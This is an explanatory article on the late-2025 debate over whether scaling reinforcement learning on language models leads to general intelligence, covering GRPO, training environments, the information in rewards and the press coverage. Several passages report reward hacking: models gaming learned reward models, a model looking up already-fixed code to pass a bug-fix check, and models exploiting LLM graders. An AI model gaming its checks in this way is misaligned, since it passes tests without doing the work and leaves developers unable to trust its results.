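# Late-2025 claims that scaling reinforcement learning would not produce general intelligence

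## How reinforcement learning is used to train language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer system. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a training program then changes the system to make actions like the rewarded ones more likely. For years researchers used RL mainly to build programs that play board games and video games. Since 2024, companies have made it a major stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and much of those models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from RL.

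Between September and December 2025, several well-known researchers said publicly that training language models with more reinforcement learning would not by itself produce general intelligence. They included Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI; and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist. They were referring to a particular training procedure, and much of the dispute depends on how it works.

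### Tokens and pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, 2025) gives the vocabulary size as about 50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

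The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it (GPT-4 has about a trillion, according to Ord). Pretraining sets these weights. The training program shows the model a passage from a very large body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in his October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

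Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Karpathy calls it autocomplete. Developers then train it on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns to respond like an assistant while keeping what it knew. In both stages the model learns by imitation, because the correct next token at every position is the one already in the text.

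### Rewards from an automatic check

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a task, writes a response without a text to copy, and receives a score for the whole response. In the method that led to ChatGPT, the score came from a second network, called a reward model, which developers had trained to predict which replies people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, replaced the reward model with a checking function and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The check can be as simple as comparing the model's final number with the known answer or running its program against a set of tests.

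Automatic checks are attractive largely because they are simple. A learned reward model is a neural network that makes errors, and a language model trained with it tends to find outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI cited this problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as its reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. Automatic checks are harder to fool, but far from foolproof. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code in which a programmer has already fixed it.

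The training loop runs like this:

1. Take a problem that a program can check.
2. Have the model write many separate attempts. They differ because each token is a random draw.
3. Run the check on every attempt, and give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Turn the scores into a number for each attempt, its "advantage": positive if the attempt did better than the group's average, negative if worse.
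5. Adjust the model's weights so that each token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable where it stood, and each token in an attempt with a negative advantage less probable.
6. Move to new problems with the changed model.

An episode, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the graded result. The pass rate is the probability that an attempt at a given task succeeds. Step 5 is a policy gradient. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, in this case the model's rule for choosing tokens, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the weights.

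### A hundred attempts at one problem

Karpathy explained the procedure to Patel with a maths problem that the model tries many times. Three attempts reach the answer in the back of the book and 97 do not. The arithmetic depends on the algorithm, and the best-known public one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

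$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With three ones and 97 zeros, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.17. A correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.03)/0.17, about +5.7, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.03)/0.17, about −0.18. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's value. Karpathy focused on the three correct attempts, whose tokens all become more likely, but GRPO also makes the tokens in the 97 wrong attempts less likely, giving each wrong attempt about 1/32 the weight of a correct one. The values for all 100 attempts sum to zero.

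The same formula gives very different numbers at other pass rates:

| Correct attempts out of 100 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | +9.95 | −0.10 |
| 3 | +5.69 | −0.18 |
| 50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 97 | +0.18 | −5.69 |
| 100 | no signal | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures. A group of attempts that all score the same is useless for learning, so one variant of GRPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) used for its maths training, filters such groups out. Because an attempt's advantage depends wholly on how its score compares with the others in its group, developers often run GRPO with many attempts per prompt, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

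The original GRPO divides an attempt's contribution by its length, so the +5.7 has less effect on each token in a 10,000-token solution than in a 500-token one. It also limits how far a token's probability can rise or fall, relative to its value when the model wrote the attempt, before the reward for moving it further disappears, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Neither limit separates good steps from bad ones within an attempt. If a correct solution includes a false start that the model later abandoned, the false start gets +5.7 too. Karpathy's complaint that the model learns very little from an episode starts from this problem.

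An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), is designed to distinguish between moments within an attempt. Alongside the model, it trains a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well the attempt will end. The value function is typically a network about the same size as the model, so it takes a lot of compute and memory, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the only score arrives at the end. GRPO drops the value function and uses the group's average score as the baseline. But the large American laboratories don't publish their algorithms, and Dylan Patel and AJ expected in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) that they would keep using private versions of PPO. The 100-attempt example is therefore exact for GRPO but only a guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

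### From o1 to late 2026

OpenAI made the approach famous when it announced a model called o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, described large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before answering. OpenAI gave few details of the method. o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

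In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning (RL). It took a base model, skipped the usual training on example conversations, and used the GRPO algorithm to train it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, although it had not been shown examples of either. Some of the growth came from a change at step 8,200, when the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing,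 so R1, the model for the public, went through further rounds of imitation as well as RL.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the company had increased training compute by another factor of ten, with clear gains, and had used RL to teach the model when to search the web or run code. Even so, Dylan Patel and AJ judged two months later that laboratories' spending on RL was still generally small compared with their spending on pretraining. The laboratories wanted RL spending to match pretraining spending and then exceed it.

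Developers turned to RL for two reasons. First, a model trained with RL can outperform the examples it learned from. Developers need a way to check its answers rather than an expert's worked solution to each problem, and the model can find solutions that no person would have written. Second, they believed that pretraining had little room left to improve. Ord wrote in October 2025 that there had been markedly little progress in scaling it since GPT-4, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, linked the shift toward RL to the saturation of pretraining data. That belief now looks overstated. Measurements that OpenAI released in 2026 track how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unseen code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads them as evidence that pretraining has kept improving.

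By late 2026, o1, R1 and o3 were no longer current, and developers were combining pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences and RL with verifiable rewards. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, said the scale of this training was rapidly putting the full process out of most researchers' reach.

### The trade in training environments

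Scaling up RL requires more tasks and, for anything beyond pure mathematics, environments in which the model can work on them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in the industry that developed to supply both. An environment consists of the actions available to the model and the surroundings that respond to them. A task is a prompt plus a grader. One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with hundreds of tasks such as building a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. Another might be a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the tests.

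Several interviewees said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A good imitation of a complex product like the office chat program Slack could cost around $300,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Investors continued to fund suppliers of environments in 2026. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes one supplier, and *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another that builds simulated jobs.

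A training task's difficulty matters as much as its realism. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Karpathy's example of three successes in a hundred attempts is near the bottom of the range that buyers ask for.

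### RL compute and inference compute

Reasoning models use computation in both training and answering, and reports of their progress often conflate the two. RL compute changes the model's weights during training, and the developer pays for it before release. Inference compute is used to answer questions, so someone pays for it with every question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Most of the computation in an RL run also goes into generating text, which engineers call "inference" too, but it counts as RL compute because the run uses that text to update the model.

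OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one answer per question, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The model was the same throughout, so all of the improvement above 74% came from inference compute. It is harder to tell how much of the jump from GPT-4o's 12% to o1's 74% came from training and how much from inference compute, because RL had changed the weights and o1 also wrote much more before it answered.

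RL training and the computation a model uses when answering are connected, since RL teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. Tillman (2026) adds in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given more computation per task than they ever used on a task in training. How much each kind of computation improves performance has to be measured, and the answer affects whether developers pay once for training or users pay each time they use the model.

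### What "general intelligence" meant

The researchers who argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in late 2025 did not share a definition of it. Karpathy took a practical view, telling Patel that he had always doubted game-playing would lead to AGI because people want something like an accountant. He described the agents that laboratories hoped to build as employees or interns one might hire. Ord emphasized breadth. He wanted the term to describe a single system that is competent across the whole range of subjects people write about, unlike one that is superhuman at Go but loses to a child at tic-tac-toe. Sutton's standard, as Patel paraphrased it, was that a system should be able to look at raw sensory data, or at a computer screen, and learn from scratch what is going on, as an animal does.

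Popular use of the term "AGI" is even looser. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, described a recurring cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI, but it starts to seem dumb after about a month of use. The stricter meanings also differ from one another. A program that did an accountant's job perfectly, but had learned everything it knew from human writing before its first day, would fit Karpathy's description but not Sutton's.

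## What each researcher said, and how strong the claim was

The three best-known statements come from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interviews with Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever, recorded between September and November 2025. Patel published his own view on 2 December. The interviews last more than four hours in total, and the speakers qualified their claims, but few of those qualifications appeared in headlines.

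### Sutton: imitation is the wrong place to start

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and helped invent policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. He objects to the pretraining that laboratories do before reinforcement learning, not to reinforcement learning itself.

In Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, released on 26 September 2025, Sutton said that large language models are about "mimicking people". He argued that they learn what a person said in some situation, so they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen in the world after they act. He also said that they lack a goal, that without one nothing makes one output better than another, and that trying to manage without one is "exactly starting in the wrong place". When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replied that it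 isn't a substantive one, because predicting tokens has no influence on which tokens arrive.

RL does supply a goal, and Patel pointed to the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics. But he compared mathematics to planning, where a machine can compute the consequences of its assumptions, and said that in the physical world it has to learn the consequences by acting.

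Sutton's view of starting with a language model and letting it learn from experience afterwards was milder than his reputation in this debate suggests. "There's never any reason why that has to be bad," he said, but in practice it had always turned out badly. He speculated that this happens because researchers become attached to methods that rely on human knowledge, and then more scalable methods overtake them. He had described the pattern in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, on how methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in what people know.

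That is an argument from precedent, and it is not obvious which side of the precedent language models belong on. They contain a great deal of human knowledge, but they also use enormous amounts of computation, and many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to scale them up. Sutton called it "an interesting question" and expected systems that learn from experience to win eventually, but he did not name a year.

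Patel uses the phrase "dead end" in his title and introduction. His introduction also shifts the emphasis of Sutton's argument. In Patel's summary, Sutton's complaint is that language models can't learn on the job, but Sutton began by arguing that they imitate people and have no goal.

Sutton has a commercial interest in being right. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. But he was already making the general argument in 2019, well before he could have been promoting a rival to ChatGPT.

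### Karpathy: hard but tractable, about ten years

Karpathy answered Sutton on 1 October in a blog post, *Animals vs. Ghosts*. In a passage quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that today's research is "about summoning ghosts", meaning imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, and not about building animals. Patel's interview with Karpathy followed on 17 October.

Karpathy told Patel that he had said this would be the decade of agents, rather than the year of agents, in reaction to "over-prediction" in the industry. He used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex daily and found them extremely impressive. But he said "they just don't work" as substitutes for an employee, because they were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer reliably and did not remember what a user told them. He called these problems tractable but difficult, and added that "it just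 feels like a decade to me".

Karpathy described the ten years as intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed or fail, and he gave no calculation for it. Some of that intuition came from Tesla, where he led work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. He had taken a flawless ride in an early Waymo around 2014, and more than a decade later he still did not regard self-driving as finished. He called the work in between a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of effort. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need another five to seven and a half years to reach 99.99%.

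The analogy probably makes agents look slower than they are. Patel objected that a software agent costs far less to copy than a car, and Karpathy agreed that purely digital things are much easier to change than physical ones. He kept the comparison mainly because errors in serious software can be as harmful as errors on the road, for instance by exposing millions of people's personal data.

Karpathy gave the ten-year figure when asked about agents that could work like an employee or intern. Patel's title applies it to AGI, which Karpathy defines, as OpenAI originally did, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Karpathy said people now usually leave physical work out of the definition, which he considered a major concession. The title is fair, because he used the ten-year figure for AGI himself after the interview.

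"Reinforcement learning is terrible," Karpathy told Patel, adding that everything before it was much worse. He had already said on X in August that he was bearish on it. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he called its reward functions "super sus", slang for highly suspicious. He thought the field needed "three or four or five more" major changes to its training algorithms, but guessed that in ten years AI would still be a giant neural network that learns by gradient descent, with better data, hardware, software and algorithms each contributing a similar share of the progress.

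The day after the interview appeared, Karpathy compared his forecast with other people's in a post quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). He said he was "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with his Twitter timeline or a San Francisco AI house party, but "still quite optimistic" compared with the growing number of people who dismiss or doubt AI. If his ten-year estimate is five to ten times as long as the partygoers', they expect AGI in one to two years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, did the same calculation in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* and concluded that the parties must be crazy.

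Public forecasts at the time varied more than that. Roytburg (2025) lists several in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is roughly double Altman's and several times the other two.

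Karpathy had less to gain commercially than Sutton or Sutskever. His company, Eureka Labs, was building a course on AI, and he was waiting for models good enough to act as tutors. He attributed some of the industry's optimism to fundraising, but said he was "actually optimistic" himself. He later described December 2025 as a tipping point in his own use of agents (Fortune, 2026).

### Sutskever: continued improvement, with something missing

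Sutskever co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

In a much-quoted line from Patel's 25 November interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that what people were doing "will go some distance and then peter out". He continued, "It will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'." By "it" he meant a kind of system that nobody yet knew how to build, and he thought much depended on understanding how to make generalization reliable. Earlier he had said he didn't think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though "it would be different, for sure".

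Patel asked when a system might learn as well as a human and become superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years. Patel then used the phrase "stalls out" to describe what would happen to the other companies in the meantime, and Sutskever adopted it. He thought they could still earn "stupendous revenue", although competition might leave them without profits.

Three days later he clarified his position on X. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder called this walking back his comments. That is partly right, because he dropped the suggestion that progress would plateau. "Peter out" normally means that progress fades away, and he had accepted "stalling out" without protest.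 But he had already said in the interview that the methods would continue to improve and that something would be missing.

Sutskever did not say what the missing thing was. He told Patel that he had many opinions about how people learn so efficiently, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He has a commercial interest in saying that the current approach is insufficient, because investors would otherwise have less reason to fund SSI, which has what he called a different technical approach. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that his rivals had to divide their computing power among many projects, and that nobody needs the largest computers to show that a new idea works.

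This is both his view of the science and his pitch for the company, and outsiders can't judge whether SSI has found anything because it keeps its work secret. He does seem to believe it. He turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI, which was then raising money at a valuation of $32 billion.

### Patel: a dilemma for the optimists

Patel is a podcaster, not an AI researcher, but his essays became part of the debate. On 17 November he published a post on how little information a model gains from reinforcement learning. In his 2 December essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

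Patel thinks people who expect human-level AI soon and also favour the current scale-up of RL hold conflicting beliefs. Laboratories were buying environments to teach models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-like AI isn't close if they won't.

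An optimist could reply that skills taught in advance can earn money and speed up research before a better learner exists, so teaching them could make sense even if they soon become obsolete. An optimist could also reply that RL might produce the better learner. Patel had raised that possibility himself in October, when he asked Karpathy whether training a model across many linked sessions could make it learn to retain what it needs. Karpathy doubted it, because a model restarts from the same point whenever its context is empty. These replies weaken the dilemma as an objection to teaching skills one by one now, though it remains a good objection to doing so indefinitely.

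Patel's interests run mostly the other way. One of his sponsors, Labelbox, sells RL environments, and another, Google, was advertising Gemini on the show.

### Sorting the claims by strength

There are three distinct claims. The first is that progress with current methods will stop. The second is that progress will continue but won't produce something that general intelligence requires. The third, and most radical, is that language models are the wrong foundation and researchers will have to start over with something else.

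| Speaker | Position | Time estimate | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutton | Wrong foundation | No year attached to the prediction | Co-founder of Oak Lab, which builds agents that learn from experience |
| Karpathy | Progress continues, with several major pieces missing | About 10 years, for agents that work like employees and for AGI | Eureka Labs, an education company |
| Sutskever | Progress continues, with something important missing | 5 to 20 years, for a system that learns as well as a human | SSI, which is pursuing a different technical approach |
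| Patel | Progress continues, without learning on the job for now | Bearish in the short term, bullish in the long term | Sponsors who sell AI models and RL environments |

None of the four held to the claim that progress would stop. Sutskever came closest with "peter out," but he held to that for only three days. Karpathy's claim was the mildest, since he expected the missing parts to come from more work of a familiar kind. Sutskever thought the field lacked a principle of machine learning. He had ideas about what it was but was not sure they were correct.

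Sutton made the strongest claim in the sense that he would have researchers abandon the most, but his claim could be true even if language models keep improving. He accepted that they get better as people put more knowledge into them. He thought this traps researchers, because the familiar method keeps improving until a different one overtakes it. Better models alone are therefore little evidence against him. Improvement that comes from the models' own experience is stronger evidence, because he thought a language model was a poor starting point for learning from experience.

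Karpathy's estimate of ten years falls within Sutskever's range of five to twenty, but they were predicting different things. Karpathy meant a system that can do people's jobs, while Sutskever meant one that can *learn* to do them. Sutskever said that by the usual standard "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continuing to learn. He pictured a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows rather little and could be sent off to become a doctor or a programmer. A model with excellent ready-made skills but no ability to acquire more might meet Karpathy's definition for digital work but not Sutskever's.

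### What the press made of it

The claims in the headlines were stronger than those in the interviews. On 20 October, Fortune (2025) said in a headline that AI agents would take a decade even to work. Karpathy did say that agents "just don't work", but he was comparing them with a hired employee, and a minute earlier he had praised the ones he used every day. The next day Roytburg asked in a headline whether Karpathy had popped the AI bubble, and quoted the head of a prediction-market company: "If this Karpathy interview doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will." Karpathy had told Patel that he was not sure that companies were overbuilding, and that he expected people to use the computing capacity then being built.

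Roytburg reported Karpathy's objection that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". Roytburg also repeated Karpathy's comparison of himself with more optimistic forecasters, but left out the part of the post where he said he was much more optimistic than the sceptics. Mowshowitz more accurately read Karpathy as pushing back against very short timelines without thinking AGI was far off "in any normal person sense".

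News coverage also simplified what Sutskever said. The Deep View's headline, *LLMs won't get us to AGI*, was close to what he believed about current methods, but it used vocabulary he had criticized in the interview. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported that the "age of scaling" was ending. Sutskever had used that phrase, but he had said the dates were approximate and acknowledged that companies were still scaling RL. A reader could easily have concluded that bigger training runs would bring no further gains, which he had not said even before the clarification.

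The coverage also grouped the critics together despite their disagreements. Roytburg quoted a podcast host who linked Karpathy's interview to Sutton's supposed "dead end" remark and described the technology community as suffering whiplash. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* placed Karpathy "in line with" Sutton because both wanted models to learn by interacting with environments. The comparison has some basis, since Karpathy did want his ghosts to become more like animals over time. But he had published a blog post disagreeing with Sutton two weeks before the interview, and disagreed with Sutton again during it.

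### The critics against one another

The sharpest disagreement is about how people and animals learn. Sutton told Patel that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct action, doesn't occur in nature. He said a theory of intelligence should ignore school as an exception. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, and he thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

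Karpathy's favourite example was a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes and can't have learned to do so by trial and error. The ability comes from evolution, and he regarded pretraining as a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine a comparable head start. He also thought people used reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. He thought reward had little to do with animals' intelligence, so he disagreed with Sutton, who wanted AI to learn much more from reward because animals do.

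Karpathy also argued from experience. In OpenAI's early years, he worked there on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It started without a language model, pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers later made progress on such agents by starting with a pretrained model. This fits how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and it is decent evidence that pretraining helps today's methods. It doesn't refute Sutton, whose ideal agent would learn constantly by predicting what was about to happen and correcting itself when it was wrong, rather than waiting for rare rewards.

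Sutskever agreed with neither of them. He told Patel that humans are "semi-RL agents", who pursue one reward until they tire of it and then pursue another. He said human learners have a robust value function, an internal sense of how well they are doing, and suggested that emotions help to shape it. A teenager learning to drive, for example, can tell at once that they are driving badly, without waiting for a final score. He expected AI developers to use value functions more, and when Patel mentioned DeepSeek's difficulty in training one, he said this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". Karpathy was more doubtful about a related remedy, in which one language model grades another's partial solutions. He thought the model being trained would almost certainly learn to exploit the grader.

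Sutskever said the fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He considered value functions a lesser issue and said that anything they make possible is also possible without them, "just more slowly". On this view, a laboratory that perfected its reward signal would train its models more efficiently, but they would still generalize poorly.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. If a laboratory trained a pretrained language model further with RL, and the model could then learn a new job from experience and keep what it had learned, that would remove Patel's main reason for caution and much of Sutskever's. It would also show that Sutton was wrong to reject pretrained language models as a starting point.

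## How much a model can learn from one reward

Karpathy's main complaint about reinforcement learning is that a model gets very little feedback from each attempt. It can write thousands of tokens on a maths problem and receive a single reward for all of them, which he described to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". He said people learn differently, because someone who has solved a problem goes back over the solution and works out which parts went well. Patel had given the example of a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, but hardly any of it from the final result.

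Ord and Patel both quantify this worry. They argue that a pass-or-fail grade carries very little information relative to the computation needed to get it, and this part of their argument is close to arithmetic. It is much less clear that a model therefore learns little from RL, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 found large gains in mathematics from very few bits.

### How many tokens it takes to earn a bit

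A bit is the information gained from learning the result of a fair coin toss. More generally, learning that an event with probability $p$ has happened gives $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less likely events give more information.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token, because that is the information needed to pick one token out of its whole vocabulary. Once the model knows how common each token is, only about 11 bits are left to learn. Once it can also use the context, Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain for most of pretraining.

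The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000, so Ord took 10,000 as a reasonable minimum episode length for RL training on long reasoning. One bit per episode is then 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits per token in pretraining. The yield is lower still for agents because their tasks are longer. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guessed that about a million of those tokens were output, which would put the yield below a millionth of a bit per token.

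Ord stressed that these figures are the most a model could learn from each token, and that it may learn much less. He checked the pretraining figure against the size of GPT-4, which has roughly a trillion weights of about 30 bits each. Dividing that storage by 10 trillion training tokens gives 3 bits per token, which matches his estimate.

The agreement is probably a coincidence, because a model can't fill every bit of its weights with things it has learned. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), Tan, Du and Feng trained a small model to memorize random sequences, and it stored about 4 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could keep only 0.4 bits from each training token, and Ord's ratios shrink to about an eighth. Newer models train on far more text for their size, so they can store less per token. Patel put the storage of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 0.07 bits per training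 token, which is 700 times the ceiling for a 10,000-token episode, not 30,000 times. The gap is still large, even though this comparison favours RL by setting what a model could keep from pretraining against the most that RL could offer it.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

One bit per episode is itself generous. In his post of 17 November, Patel worked out how the figure depends on the pass rate. Suppose the answer to a question is a single token, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. In pretraining the text reveals the right answer, which is worth

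$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits.}$$

In RL the model guesses and gets a pass or a fail. A pass happens with probability $p$ and carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fail happens with probability $1-p$ and carries $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. On average, then, the grade is worth at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

| Pass rate | Bits if the text reveals the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
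| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 3% | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 97% | 0.04 | 0.19 |

A model that guesses at random from 100,000 tokens learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, because the guess was nearly certain to be wrong. For the same reason, buyers of training tasks want ones that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

Patel thought the table made RL look better than it is. He assumed that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, so a model starting at a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 would spend most of its training at pass rates where grades carry almost no information. Readers objected that the scaling laws he had in mind describe a model's prediction error, not its pass rate. Someone who wants a reliable product may also find that most of the work is in going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The objection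 is fair, but grades also carry little information at those high pass rates.

The bottom row seems to show RL beating pretraining, and readers caught a mistake there too. The middle column counts only the cases in which the answer that the model gave probability $p$ turns out to be right. When another answer is right, the text reveals that one, which is a bigger surprise. The fair comparison averages over all the possible answers. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Learning the right one is worth

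$$0.5\times 1+0.3\times 1.74+0.2\times 2.32\approx 1.49 \text{ bits,}$$

while submitting the likeliest answer and getting a pass or fail is worth 1 bit. If the model draws its answer at random, as it does in RL, the average drops to 0.91. The rule holds generally, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a guess passes, whereas a fail doesn't reveal the right answer. The two are equal only when there are just two possible answers. So a label is never less informative than a grade, and the correction leaves RL looking slightly worse than Patel had made it look.

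When a problem has a single right answer, grading many attempts at it provides little information, because all attempts that reach the same answer get the same grade. A hundred attempts can give at most 100 different answers, and either one of those is right or none is, so there are at most 101 possible patterns of grades. The grades for the whole group therefore provide at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits, of information. If each attempt in Karpathy's example ran to 10,000 tokens, the model would write a million tokens for those 6.7 bits.

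The signal is this limited even though the training program adjusts billions of weights after each group. The program computes the direction of the adjustment from text that the model wrote itself, and the grades determine only whether to push the model towards that text or away from it, and how hard.

### Which steps deserve the credit

Even when a model deserves its one-bit reward, the reward doesn't show which of 10,000 tokens led to the success. Working that out is called credit assignment. Karpathy thinks RL does it terribly, because a false start inside a successful attempt gets the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem, which he called "noise."

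He is right about any single attempt. Over many attempts, though, good steps turn up more often in the successes and bad steps more often in the failures, so much of the noise cancels. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) gives a proof for tasks where the only reward comes at the end. Write $p(s_t)$ for the model's chance of success given the text so far, $s_t$, and $a_t$ for the token it writes next. The average credit for that token is then

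$$A(s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1})-p(s_t).$$

Suppose the model currently has a 10% chance of solving a problem. A line that raises the chance to 30% gets an average credit of +0.2. A false start that lowers it to 5% gets −0.05, even though GRPO reinforces it in the occasional attempt that recovers. The paper derives a similar result for GRPO, where the effect comes from comparisons within each group.

Measurements of real training runs fit this picture. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that single updates look noisy, but over many updates the model's weights and outputs move roughly in a straight line. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) used this pattern to train a small Qwen model for only the first 15 to 20% of a run, then extended the line in place of the remaining training. The resulting model scored 71.6%, against 71.5% for the fully trained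 version.

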